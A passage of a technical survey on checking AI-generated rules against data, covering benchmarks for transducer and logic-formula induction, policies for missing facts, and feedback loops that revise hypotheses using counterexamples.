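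A learner that can make membership queries, which let it choose its own inputs, could ask for the output on baa. In 1987 Angluin showed how to learn any regular language from these queries together with equivalence queries, in which the learner asks whether a hypothesis is correct and gets a counterexample if it isn't. *Learning automata and transducers* (2020) derives a version of this method that finds the smallest subsequential transducer, under the same conditions as an earlier algorithm by Vilar.

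Anyone who has the hidden transducer can answer equivalence queries exactly by comparing it with the hypothesis. If the learner proposed the ISL reading of the rule and the OSL reading was correct, the reply could be the counterexample baa. With such answers, the learner doesn't need to know k or whether the function is ISL or OSL, as long as the function is subsequential.

### What InductionBench gives the model

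*InductionBench* gives each model a characteristic sample, usually with extra pairs, and requires it to return the shortest list of rules that reproduces the sample. The prompt also states the function class, k and the alphabet. The model can't make queries.

This information can be essential. One problem in the public dataset has eight letters, a to h, and three ISL rules with k = 2:

- g becomes h after a.
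- h becomes b after g.
- e becomes d after g.

The dataset has 123 input–output pairs, with strings of up to six letters. The ISL and OSL readings of these rules differ only on inputs that contain agh or age. For example, agh becomes ahb if "after g" refers to the input, but ahh if it refers to the output, where the g has already become an h. None of the 123 inputs contains either sequence, so the data fit both readings, and only the prompt determines which is correct.

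Hua and colleagues worried that someone could get a high score by running a known learning algorithm, so they also made a variant that leaves out the class and k. That would make problems like this one unfair, because a model could find all three rules and still have to guess how they apply to agh.

Hua and colleagues set up a second leaderboard for input–output strictly local (IOSL) functions, which depend on the last k − 1 symbols of both the input and the output. They say no known algorithm can reliably learn these functions from finite data, which seems too pessimistic. Only finitely many combinations of recent input and output symbols are possible, so by their definition an IOSL function has finitely many different sets of tails. It is therefore subsequential and has a unique smallest transducer, so the algorithm that Oncina and García published in 1991 for subsequential functions should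 apply. However, the benchmark's samples may lack the examples that algorithm needs.

### How InductionBench scores an answer

The benchmark compares answers without building transducers. It measures the precision and recall of the model's list of rules, and the list's compatibility, which is 1 if the list gives the right output for every string in the sample and 0 otherwise.

For ISL functions, compatibility is a much stronger test than an ordinary check against examples. The sample includes every string of up to k letters, which is enough to determine a function with a window of k letters. So if the model's rules also use windows of at most k letters, passing proves that they match the hidden function on all strings. Rules with longer windows could pass and still be wrong on strings outside the sample.

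The argument is weaker for OSL functions that delete letters, because the simplified definition of a characteristic sample includes every input whose output has at most k symbols. There can be infinitely many such inputs, and any actual sample can contain only some of them. For example, if a rule deletes b after the output ba, then bab, babb, babbb and so on all become ba.

Recall and precision measure whether the model found the minimal description. They count only exact matches, so a list of rules that is correct but too long can score poorly. A model could write a separate rule for every window and get the function exactly right, but its precision would be very low.

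They can also score nearly correct answers too low. With the letters a, b and c, some models replaced the rule "c becomes b after ab" with three rules that change c to b after aab, bab and cab. This answer scores 0 on both recall and precision, although it is wrong only when the string begins with abc. Compatibility would also be 0, but that score is deserved because the two functions differ on abc.

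### Results

For each combination of settings, Hua and colleagues generated ten random functions. These are the ISL results for functions with four letters and three rules, where the sample was twice the minimum size:

| Model | Compatible, k = 2 | Compatible, k = 3 | Compatible, k = 4 | Recall, k = 4 | Precision, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 90% | 80% | 10% | 73% | 60% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 10% | 0% | 37% | 22% |
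| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 10% | 0% | 13% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3% |

With k = 4, o3-mini found most of the individual rules but got only one function in ten completely right, because a single missing or wrong rule makes the whole function count as wrong. There are 256 windows of four letters and about 2.8 million ways to choose three of them.

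Each percentage is based on only ten functions, so a score of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. The results also contain at least one impossible entry, a recall of 30% with a precision of zero for o1-mini. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the effect of k is large and appears for nearly every model.

The number of rules mattered mainly when the window was large. With four letters and k = 4, o3-mini's compatibility was 60% for functions with one rule, 40% for two and 10% for three. With k = 2, it was at least 90% in all three cases. Alphabet size had no consistent effect. For three rules and k = 4, o3-mini's compatibility was 20% with two letters, 50% with three and 10% with four.

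When a model missed a rule, its list usually contained no similar rule. The next most common problem was a condition that was too short, which made the rule apply too often. Models rarely paired the right condition with the wrong replacement.

Extra examples made the models worse. Average compatibility fell almost to zero when the sample was four or five times the minimum size. Repeating the original examples to make the prompt equally long lowered compatibility much less, so prompt length doesn't explain most of the drop. The larger samples also didn't make the test much harder to pass, because a wrong ISL list with windows of at most k letters already fails on the minimum sample. An algorithm with a characteristic sample would have returned the same function every time, so the models weren't reliably carrying out such an algorithm.

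The main leaderboard has 1,080 problems, with k from 2 to 4, alphabets of five to eight letters, and three to five rules. Of the five models listed, o3-mini has the highest average compatibility, 5.69%. This figure depends heavily on how Hua and colleagues weight the problems. They weight each problem in proportion to its number of possible windows, so the problems with k = 4 carry about 86% of the total weight. No model solved any of these, and a model that solved all the rest would score only about 14%. With logarithmic weights, which are more even, o3-mini scores 33.93%.

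### Newer models and longer sequences of rules

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) tested some newer ones on a related task. The hidden rule is a sequence of find-and-replace steps, such as replacing every c with wa, and each step works on the output of the one before. The task imitates how historical linguists reconstruct sound changes, where order matters. In Tusom, for instance, words lost a final n, and a final i became a different vowel. The old word for "snail", lin, underwent both changes, which was possible only because the n disappeared first and left the i at the end.

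The easier version has 1,008 problems with two to five steps and five examples each. GPT-5 solved 72.4% of them, gpt-oss-120b 62.5% and o3-mini 19.6%. OpenAI released GPT-5 and o3-mini in the same year, so the large gap between them suggests that the *InductionBench* scores are badly out of date. The harder version has 50 examples per problem and many more steps. GPT-5 had moderate success with 20 steps, but solve rates on the hardest problems stayed below 5%, even with a lot of computation.

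Naik and colleagues accept any sequence of find-and-replace steps that gives the right outputs for the examples. They could have checked exactly whether the sequence is equivalent to the true rule, at least for the easier problems. A transducer can carry out each step with at most three states, because the text to find has at most three letters. Chaining five steps produces a transducer with at most 3⁵, or 243, states, which is easy to reduce and compare. With 20 steps the limit is about 3.5 billion states, although most of them might be unreachable or redundant.

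But the exact check would be unfair here, because the examples aren't a characteristic sample. If every c in the five inputs comes after a w, the examples don't show whether the hidden step replaces c with x or wc with wx. Even when Naik and colleagues gave models the correct steps in the wrong order, only 242 of the 919 problems had a single order that fitted the examples.

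## Checking when some facts are unknown

The checks on finite worlds described so far need a complete record of the facts, but real records often have gaps. For example, a web crawler may time out before reading all the links on a page, or a medical file may not mention whether the patient smokes. The checker then needs a policy for missing facts, and the same hypothesis can pass under one policy and fail under another.

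### Three ways to handle a gap

In the earlier example of three web pages, page 1 links to pages 2 and 3, page 2 links only to itself, page 3 has no links, and only page 2 is in English. The hidden rule is "every R-successor of x has P", so the labels are {2, 3}.

Now suppose that nobody recorded whether page 1 links to page 3, so R(1, 3) is unknown. A completion assigns true or false to every unknown fact, so this world has two completions. If R(1, 3) is true, the formula's extension is {2, 3}. If it is false, page 1 links only to page 2, which is in English, so the extension is {1, 2, 3}. The checker could use any of these policies:

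- *Closed world.* Treat every unlisted fact as false. The extension is then {1, 2, 3}, so the formula fails.
- *Existential.* Accept the formula if at least one completion gives the right labels. The formula passes, because R(1, 3) could be true.
- *Universal.* Accept the formula only if every completion gives the right labels. The formula fails, because R(1, 3) could be false.

Two of the three policies therefore reject the very rule that produced the labels.

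The missing fact affects only some formulas. "x has no R-successor other than itself" gives {2, 3} in both completions, so it passes all three checks. "Some R-successor of x has P" gives {1, 2} in both and fails all three. A formula that passes the universal check always passes the other two, because setting all the unknown facts to false is one of the completions.

A pass on the existential check is weaker evidence when more facts are missing. If nobody had recorded any of the nine possible links, the "every" formula would pass against all eight possible sets of labels, because one could assume that each page labeled "no" links to a page that isn't in English and that each page labeled "yes" has no links. The universal check would instead reject the formula against all eight.

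### How a solver decides

A world with u unknown facts has 2ᵘ completions. A world of eight objects with 25 unknown facts has about 34 million. Instead of trying them one by one, a checker can give the problem to an SMT solver such as Z3, with each unknown fact as a true-or-false variable.

Write r for R(1, 3). After grounding, the "every" formula for page 1 reduces to "not r", because its known link leads to a page in English and page 3 isn't in English. The formula is true of pages 2 and 3 whatever r is. The two checks then ask the solver different questions:

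- For the existential check, is there a completion in which every label is right? The solver answers with r = true, so the formula passes.
- For the universal check, is there a completion in which at least one label is wrong? The solver answers with r = false, so the formula fails. If the solver had shown that no such completion exists, the formula would have passed.

When a hypothesis passes the existential check or fails the universal one, the solver returns a completion that anyone can check. The opposite verdicts are harder to confirm because they depend on the solver's answer that no such completion exists.

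A single completion also has to fit all the labels in a world. Suppose the labels are {3} and the formula is "every R-successor of x has P, and x is not an R-successor of anything". The label of page 1 is right only if r is true, and the label of page 3 is right only if r is false. A checker that chose a completion separately for each page would wrongly accept this formula. But different worlds can have different completions, since their facts are independent.

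### The same choice in databases and logic programs

Database researchers have studied missing data for decades. They call an answer certain if it is true in every complete database that the incomplete one could represent, which is the universal standard. *Querying Incomplete Data* (2023) notes that computing certain answers is intractable for first-order queries in general, and that some queries have no certain answers.

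SQL, the standard database language, uses a method that takes less computation, with a third truth value, "unknown". According to *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020), earlier work showed that this method can miss answers that are certain and return answers that aren't. For example, if a patient's smoking status is blank, a search for patients who either smoke or don't smoke will leave that patient out, although the condition is true either way. If a payment has no invoice number, one common way of searching for invoices without a payment can list an invoice as unpaid even though the payment may have been for that invoice.

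In inductive logic programming, the corresponding terms are brave and cautious. They come from answer set programming, in which one program can have several answer sets, each a set of facts that could hold together. *Turning 30* (2020) explains that a brave learner looks for a program with at least one answer set that covers the examples, while a cautious learner looks for one whose answer sets all cover them.

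Some programs can't be learned with either method alone. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) gives the example of constraints, which only rule out answer sets. A brave learner's examples never require a constraint, because they only describe what some answer set should contain. The ILASP system therefore combines the two methods, as *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) describes. Its examples are partial descriptions of answer sets. Each positive example must fit at least one answer set of the learned program, and no negative example may fit any.

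### Hidden facts in INDUCTION

Batzoglou uses the existential check for the 200 *INDUCTION* problems with hidden facts. Each problem has three worlds of six to nine objects. It gives the model all the labels but marks 20% of the facts about R, or about R and S, as unknown. A formula passes if the unknown facts in each world can be filled in so that the formula gives the right labels.

The universal check would not work for this task because it would reject the correct answer to every one of the 80 harder problems. In these problems, Batzoglou kept a world only if the reference formula gave a wrong label either when all the unknown facts were true or when all of them were false.

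But the existential check is lenient, as Batzoglou acknowledges. A long formula with many alternatives can treat each world as a separate case and rely on convenient values for the unknown facts. He therefore also reports how many formulas passed with at most 25 more nodes than the reference formula:

| System | Passed | Passed within the size limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 59.5% |
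| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| Grok4 | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| General Z3 search | 100.0% | not reported |

Most of GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 came from long formulas. On the harder problems, GPT-5.4 passed 70 out of 80, but only 23 of those formulas were within the limit.

The Z3 search solved every problem with unknown facts, compared with 48.8% of the fully observed ones. This is partly because the problems with unknown facts have only three worlds, while the fully observed ones have up to ten. Still, because a general search can always pass this test, passing it is weak evidence that a formula is the hidden rule.

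The solver can also measure how badly a formula fails by finding the completion with the fewest wrong labels. Five of the 135 GPT-5.4 answers analyzed failed, and each had just one wrong label in its best completion. For most other models, the majority of failed formulas had at least three wrong labels.

### ABD and rules with exceptions

Batzoglou's *ABD* (2026) compares all three policies on a related task. It uses default rules, which normally hold but allow exceptions. "Birds fly" is a default, and penguins are an exception. Each default in the benchmark has the form

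∀x (condition(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → conclusion(x))

where Ab(x) means that x is abnormal, and so exempt from the rule. One default is that any object with an R-successor that has P normally has Q.

The model is given several worlds, without labels, in which some objects break the default. It must write one formula, α(x), that defines the exceptions in every world. The checker replaces Ab with α and tests whether the default now holds for every object. The generator usually starts from a reference formula, but any formula that repairs the default is valid.

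The three web pages can illustrate this too. Let the default be "pages link only to pages in English", and let R(1, 3) be unknown again. If page 1 links to page 3, it breaks the default and has to be an exception. If it doesn't, no exceptions are necessary. These are the results for four possible definitions, where the cost is the number of exceptions:

| Which pages are exceptions? | If R(1, 3) is true | If R(1, 3) is false | Existential check | Universal check |
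|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | default broken | holds, 0 exceptions | valid, cost 0 | invalid |
| Pages that link to another page | holds, 1 exception | holds, 1 exception | valid, cost 1 | valid, cost 1 |
| Pages with at least two links | holds, 1 exception | holds, 0 exceptions | valid, cost 0 | valid, cost 1 |
| All | holds, 3 exceptions | holds, 3 exceptions | valid, cost 3 | valid, cost 3 |

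The last row shows why validity alone is too easy a goal. If every page is an exception, the default never applies, so nothing can violate it. A model could solve every problem in the benchmark with "x has P or x doesn't have P", which is true of all objects.

Batzoglou therefore also scores the number of exceptions. The existential check uses the smallest number in any completion where the default holds, and the universal check uses the largest number in any completion. He compares this score with a lower bound, for which Z3 chooses the exceptions in each world freely, without having to describe them by a formula. In the web example, the lower bound is 0 for the existential check and 1 for the universal one. In the benchmark, a single formula has to work in all the worlds, so the bound may be unreachable, and the gap can make a model look worse than it is.

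The formula also can't use certain predicates from the default's conclusion. Otherwise, if the default were "objects with P normally have Q", a model could simply define the exceptions as the objects without Q.

The benchmark has 600 problems based on seven defaults. In 195 of them the model sees every fact, with unlisted facts counting as false. Another 243 use the existential check, and 162 use the universal one. The worlds have 9 to 12 objects, and each world needs at least one exception but no more than one for every five objects. As in *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou kept adding worlds to eliminate simple rival formulas. A rival was eliminated if it was invalid or if it needed noticeably more exceptions than the reference formula, typically two more.

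### Results on new worlds

Batzoglou tested eleven models between January and March 2026, so newer models may do better. He also checked each formula on five held-out worlds per problem, from the same generator but without the step that eliminates rivals. A formula counts as valid only if it works in all the worlds of a set. These are the overall results for six of the models:

| Model | Valid on the given worlds | Valid on held-out worlds | Exceptions per given world above the lower bound | Average formula size |
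|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.04 | 6.9 |

The last two columns cover only formulas that were valid on the given worlds. Among these, GPT-5.4's formulas had the fewest exceptions, fewer on average than the reference formulas. But they were very long, and most failed on the new worlds.

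In one problem, objects with an R-successor that has P normally have an S-successor with Q. Gemini 3 defined the exceptions as objects with exactly one R-successor that has P. This definition worked in all ten given worlds, with 30 exceptions in total. It failed in three of the five new worlds, where some objects that broke the default had two or more such R-successors.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same problem with "x has an R-successor that has P", which was valid in all five new worlds. Batzoglou presents this as a rule that generalizes because it makes no assumptions about the number of R-successors. But the rule is also the default's own condition, so every object the default would cover becomes an exception. The default therefore never applies, and the answer is valid in any world and any completion. This is only slightly less trivial than marking every object as an exception. The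 rule produced 34 exceptions in the ten given worlds, where the lower bound was 12.

So an answer can be trivially valid on new worlds too, and some of the high held-out scores may come from answers like this one. The prompt for the universal problems may even encourage such answers, because its sample answer makes every object with P an exception, which completely disables two of the seven defaults.

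Other formulas stayed valid on new worlds without disabling the default. In one of the universal problems, objects with an R-successor that has P normally have Q. Claude Opus 4.6 defined the exceptions as objects that have P and at least one R-successor, and whose R-successors all have P. The cost of this definition equalled the lower bound on the given worlds, and it was valid on all the new ones. GPT-5.2 defined the exceptions as objects with exactly one R-successor, which has P. This definition had the same cost on the given worlds but failed on one new world.

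The policies also seem to affect how formulas fail. When a formula from a strong model stayed valid on new worlds, its gap above the lower bound typically grew by more than one exception per world with all facts visible, by about one with the existential check, and hardly at all with the universal check. Batzoglou concludes that formulas mainly fail by becoming invalid under the universal check, and by needing too many exceptions under the other two. This fits Grok 4.1 Fast, whose validity fell from 95% to 85% on the existential problems and from 96% to 69% on the universal ones. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, since its validity fell about equally on both, from 98% to 51% and from 99% to 49%.

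GPT-5.2 gave valid formulas for 85% of the fully observed problems, 92% of the existential ones and 100% of the universal ones, even though the universal check is at least as strict as the existential one for any given formula and world. These percentages can't be used to tell which check is harder, because the problems differ. Batzoglou hid 20% of the R facts and 10% of the S facts in the existential problems, but only 4% to 8% of either in the universal ones, to keep those solvable.

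### Choosing a policy

The closed-world assumption is appropriate when the record is complete. If a railway timetable doesn't list a train at 9:15, there is no train at 9:15. A logic puzzle's designers can also guarantee that they have listed every fact. But if a crawler stops early, the assumption treats facts about the pages as false just because the crawler didn't record them.

The existential check tests whether a hypothesis is still possible. If it fails, no values of the missing facts could make the hypothesis true. A pass shows only that some values would make it true, but the solver can then look for facts that must be true if the hypothesis is right. In the web example, the "every" formula requires that page 1 link to page 3, which someone can check by loading page 1.

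The universal check suits decisions that someone will act on without looking further. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies a similarly strict standard to AI agents that review records. In its example, a company investigates a report of a software vulnerability only if certain facts about it are established, such as a description and a link to a published advisory. A separate program records each fact as true, false or unknown, and blocks any conclusion that the established facts don't justify. On 480 tasks, an agent that had only read the requirements reported unjustified conclusions 26.7% of the time, compared with 0% when the program was in control.

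But strictness alone made the agent less useful. When the program only blocked conclusions, the agent scored an average of 30.1 out of 100 for the justified conclusions it reached. When the program also pointed out which facts to check and then checked the remaining ones itself, the score rose to 59.2, the maximum possible on these tasks. Looking up a missing fact, when possible, is often better than any policy for guessing it. The program can't correct false records, so a conclusion justified by the record can still be wrong.

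The right policy also depends on what the hypothesis claims. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses claims about code fragments, where the missing facts are the rest of the program. It counts "this code has a bug" as correct if some admissible completion of the program shows the bug. A claim that the code is safe has to hold in every admissible completion.

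Whether a claim about incomplete code is correct can depend on which completions of the code are allowed. Liu and colleagues give the example of an AI-written bug report about cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. The code in question checks the length of a string before copying it into a 40-byte buffer, and the report warned that the copy could overflow the buffer. A function outside the fragment supplies both the string and its length. If that function could be anything that compiles, it might return a long string with a short length, so the warning is correct. If the function has to return the true length, as the real one does, the warning is wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of completions as separate from the method of reasoning about them.

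A person, not the solver, has to make that choice and choose between the three policies. If R(1, 3) is missing from the record, the record doesn't show whether the crawler found no link or never finished reading the page, so someone who knows how the record was made has to supply that information. Someone also has to decide whether it would be worse to accept a wrong hypothesis or to reject a right one. If the purpose of the result is unknown, the checker can run both queries and report whether the hypothesis works in every completion, in only some, or in none.

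## Using the errors a checker finds to improve a hypothesis

When a formal hypothesis fails, the checker can return the cases the hypothesis got wrong as well as the verdict. A system can then use these cases to revise the hypothesis and check it again. In experiments, these loops usually find more hypotheses that fit the observations than repeated attempts without feedback do, but many of these hypotheses still fail on new cases.

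### Counterexample-guided revision

Suppose a checker has the hidden leap-year function and can search for a year on which a candidate program disagrees with it. The loop might go like this:

1. A model proposes `year % 4 == 0`. The checker returns 1900, which isn't a leap year.
2. The model adds an exception for multiples of 100. The checker returns 2000, which is a leap year.
3. The model adds that multiples of 400 count after all. The checker proves that no year separates the two programs, and the loop ends.

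Chan and Cotterell trace this method, counterexample-guided synthesis, to Armando Solar-Lezama's 2008 doctoral thesis. In the classic version, a solver proposes the candidates instead of a language model, and each candidate must fit every counterexample found so far. No candidate therefore comes up twice, and if there are only finitely many, the loop must end. A language model's candidates aren't guaranteed to fit the earlier counterexamples. It could fix 2000 and break 1900 again, so the checker should rerun the old counterexamples in every round.

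In the leap-year example, each counterexample is also a new observation, as it is with CodeARC's oracle. But many loops have no access to the hidden rule and check hypotheses only against observations the model has already seen. The errors then show the model what it overlooked, but they can't help it choose between rules that fit all of those observations.

### Feedback from an interpreter or from the model itself

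Qiu and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of two ways to give GPT-4 feedback on its rules. In the first, GPT-4 wrote five rules each round and an interpreter applied them to the observations. GPT-4 then received the rule that got the most observations right, along with the examples that rule got wrong and their expected and actual outputs. The loop stopped when a rule fitted every observation, or after three rounds. In the second, known as self-refine, GPT-4 applied the rules itself and gave itself feedback, with the same number of rules and rounds.

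Besides MiniSCAN and the list puzzles, the tasks included ACRE, which is about working out which objects switch on a light, and MiniARC, which has grid puzzles of 5×5 cells. The scores are the percentage of tasks in which every held-out example came out right:

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers without a rule | 28.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
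| Self-refine, 5 rules, 3 rounds | 32.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 9.2 |
| Interpreter, 5 rules, 1 round | 48.0 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 9.2 |
| Interpreter, 1 rule, 3 rounds | 47.0 | 95.0 | 52.8 | 6.9 |
| Interpreter, 5 rules, 3 rounds | 59.0 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 14.6 |
| Interpreter, 5 rules, 3 rounds, but GPT-4 applies the final rule | 47.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 5.4 |

With five rules and three rounds, refinement with the interpreter scored higher than self-refine on all four tasks. But the interpreter both supplied the feedback and applied the final rule to the held-out examples, while in self-refine GPT-4 had to apply the rule itself. In the last row, the interpreter supplies only the feedback. The resulting rules score higher than self-refine only on ACRE, and slightly lower on list functions and MiniARC.

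On MiniSCAN, both methods score zero when GPT-4 applies the rules, but GPT-4 got 67.6% of individual examples right using rules refined with the interpreter's feedback and 46.3% using self-refined rules. The feedback therefore probably led to better rules on ACRE and MiniSCAN. On the other two tasks, most of the advantage seems to come from applying the final rule accurately. Running the self-refined rules through the interpreter would be a cleaner test of whether the feedback improves the rules.

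The effect of revision is clearer in the rows that use the interpreter throughout. Going from one round to three, with five rules per round, raised the scores by 5 to 15 points, though it also let GPT-4 propose up to 15 rules instead of five. The interpreter also reduced the number of model calls, because GPT-4 didn't have to work out what each rule implied. On MiniSCAN, the loop took an average of 6.3 calls per task, compared with 31.6 for self-refine.

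Models newer than GPT-4 (2023) also sometimes fail to follow rules they have stated correctly. *PotARCin* (2026) has models write the rule of an ARC-style puzzle as a program and then use the rule in other ways, such as classifying examples or inverting the transformation. On one set of puzzles, when the program was correct, 99.1% of the models' correct answers to the other questions agreed with it, but only 21.1% of their wrong answers did. Most of these mistakes therefore contradicted a program the model had got right, although the figures don't show how common the mistakes were.

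### Repairing a formula object by object

Feedback on a failed logical formula is especially useful because the checker can list every object the formula labels incorrectly. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses these lists to repair formulas for the fully observed *INDUCTION* problems.

A formula φ with false positives needs a restriction r, giving φ ∧ r, and one with false negatives needs an extension e, giving φ ∨ e. In the example of the three web pages, "some R-successor of x has P" wrongly includes page 1 and leaves out page 3. The restriction "and x has P" removes page 1, and the extension "or x has no R-successors" adds page 3. The resulting formula fits all three pages, but it gives a different result from the hidden rule, "every R-successor of x has P", for a page that isn't in English and links only to page 2.

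The full procedure has six steps:

1. A language model sees all the worlds and labels and proposes one formula.
2. An evaluator finds every false positive and false negative.
3. A repair program tries a limited set of edits. It can delete or loosen part of the formula, or attach short restrictions and extensions from a fixed library.
4. The evaluator runs each edited formula on every object. An edit survives only if it makes the formula fully correct, reduces the number of errors, or leaves that number unchanged with a simpler formula.
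5. If a formula is fully correct, a simplifier looks for a shorter one that gives the same answer for every object.
6. The program ranks all the formulas so far, with fully correct ones first, then those with the fewest errors, then the simplest. The next prompt shows the model the best formula and the objects it still gets wrong.

The model gets at most six calls. Since old formulas stay in the ranking, a bad round can't undo earlier progress.

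In one problem, Grok 4.3 proposed "x has an S-successor with P", which had 7 false positives and 10 false negatives. The repair program changed it to "x has an S-successor that has an S-successor with P", which had no false positives and 3 false negatives. After seeing this formula and its errors, Grok 4.3 changed the final "P" to "P or Q", which made the formula correct for every object.

Batzoglou tested the method on 300 problems, chosen to leave out many of the easy ones, and on a harder subset of 64. He reports that validity, the share of problems with a fully correct formula, rose from 4.7% to 29.0% for Grok 4.3 on the larger set, and from 29.9% to 59.4% on average for six models on the harder subset. Both comparisons are between a model's first formula and the result of up to six calls, so some of the increase comes from having more attempts.

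A control with the same models, problems and maximum number of calls allows for this. It repeated the original prompt each time and kept the best formula:

| Model | Problems | First formula | Repeated prompting | Hypothesis Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 300 | 17.3% | 51.0% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 300 | 24.0% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 300 | 27.0% | 48.3% | 64.7% |
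| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64 | 57.8% | 78.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64 | 37.5% | 56.2% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 64 | 17.2% | 37.5% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 9.4% | 25.0% | 34.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 64 | 7.8% | 18.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64 | 10.9% | 21.9% | 28.1% |

Hypothesis Frontier won all nine comparisons, by 6.2 to 25.0 points, and used fewer calls each time. Two of the differences, for DeepSeek and Gemini on the harder set, are small enough to be due to chance.

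The control leaves out the feedback, the repairs and the simplification together, so it can't show directly which of them helped, but the results by round offer some clues. On the 300 problems, repairing the first formulas raised the three models' average success rate from 22.8% to 35.3% before they made a second attempt. The second call then solved 28% of the remaining problems, compared with 13% under repeated prompting, even though repeated prompting had left more of the easier problems unsolved. On the harder set, the figures were 14% and 9%. Seeing the best formula and its errors therefore seems to help a model, although it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the errors.

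In the seven runs with complete records, repair reduced the number of errors in 83% to 98% of wrong formulas but made only 1% to 8% fully correct. Batzoglou found no clear evidence that a partial repair made the model's next proposal more likely to succeed.

Running a Z3 search first, and using Hypothesis Frontier only where Z3 failed, raised the success rate by another 2.2 to 11.5 percentage points and reduced the number of model calls.

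### Prolog as the checker

Inductive logic programming systems used errors to narrow a search before language models could write logical rules. For example, Popper, which Cropper and Morel described in 2021, can eliminate a large part of the search space after a single failure. In the Lego example, the rule "Lego builders are happy" wrongly covers Bob. Any more general rule also covers him, so Popper can discard all such rules without testing them. Similarly, if a rule fails to cover Alice, Popper can discard every more specific rule, because those also fail to cover her.

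*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) replaces Popper's rule generator with a language model and keeps Prolog as the checker. The model proposes three hypotheses per round, and Prolog tests each one on all the examples. If none is correct, the next prompt describes the best one as too general, too specific or syntactically invalid, and includes some of the examples it got wrong. If a rule covers some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps it and asks for more rules to cover the rest. Unlike Popper, ALBI can't guarantee that the model will avoid hypotheses that earlier failures rule out.

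On 30 tasks from Popper's own test suite, ALBI succeeded every time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It needed only 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average, so it used little feedback. When the researchers replaced meaningful names such as `parent` with arbitrary ones, ALBI still solved every task but needed 1.9 to 2.6 rounds on average. Benterki and colleagues consider the feedback essential because 40% of the tasks took more than one round with the original names and 57% with the arbitrary ones. But a second attempt without feedback might also have worked, as repeated prompting often did in *INDUCTION*.

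Popper also solved all 30 tasks, taking 82 seconds on average compared with 334 to 1,632 seconds for ALBI. Tasks on which Popper runs out of time would better test whether a language model improves the search.

### Choosing the next observation

If a system can ask for the hidden rule's output on an input of its choice, it doesn't have to wait for a counterexample. It can choose an input on which its current hypotheses disagree. For the observations [4, 7, 9] → 4 and [2, 8, 5] → 2, the hidden rule could select the first item, the smallest item or the first even number. If these are equally likely, some queries are much more useful than others:

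| Query | First item | Smallest item | First even number | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 6] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |
| [6, 3, 8] | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.92 bits |
| [5, 3, 8] | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1.58 bits |

The last column is the entropy of the predicted outputs, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each output. The answer to the third query always identifies the rule, while the answer to the first gives no information about it.

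Chan and Cotterell apply this idea to the hidden Python functions of CodeARC. Their algorithm samples programs from a language model and groups those that give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs. It weights each program by the probability the model gave it before any queries. It makes the most informative query, discards the programs whose output doesn't match the hidden function's, and samples new ones if too few are left. It stops when one group has more than half the total weight.

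They also prove a limit on the number of queries. Suppose the correct group starts with weight p, where p is at most one half, and the programs never give any answer to a query a probability above one half. Then the algorithm needs at most log₂(1/(2p)) queries, rounded down, plus one. For p = 1/1,000, that is nine queries. However, if a wrong group starts with more weight than the correct one and fits every answer, the algorithm returns a program from the wrong group.

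The baseline was CodeARC's own agent, in which a model chooses the queries without such a calculation. Olmo3-7B's accuracy rose from 11% to 33% when it started from ten examples. Qwen2.5-7B, starting from one example, received 9.0 examples on average instead of 19.5 and was also more accurate. Ministral-8B's accuracy fell from 24% to 17% when it started from one example. All six models tested were small open models, and CodeARC's agent had the advantage of two calls to CodeARC's oracle.

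The queries may explain only part of the improvement. The same algorithm was about as accurate when it chose queries at random or for variety, and choosing the most informative queries mainly reduced the number of rounds. Much of the gain probably comes from testing about 110 programs per function, whereas the agent submitted at most about three. Testing more programs also took more model calls, 32 to 78 per function compared with 5 to 10 for the agent.

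Many runs still failed. Depending on the model, 34% to 63% settled on a wrong program, partly because the models were overconfident about their first guesses. In another 13% to 49%, none of the sampled programs fitted the examples.

### Where hypothesis search fails

Feedback does little to help if the model never proposes the right hypothesis. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied where the pipeline of Wang and colleagues fails. That pipeline reduces 64 English hypotheses to eight, then translates those into Python. They tested GPT-4o on 100 list functions, with up to ten examples for each, and used a judge model to compare the English hypotheses with the true rule.

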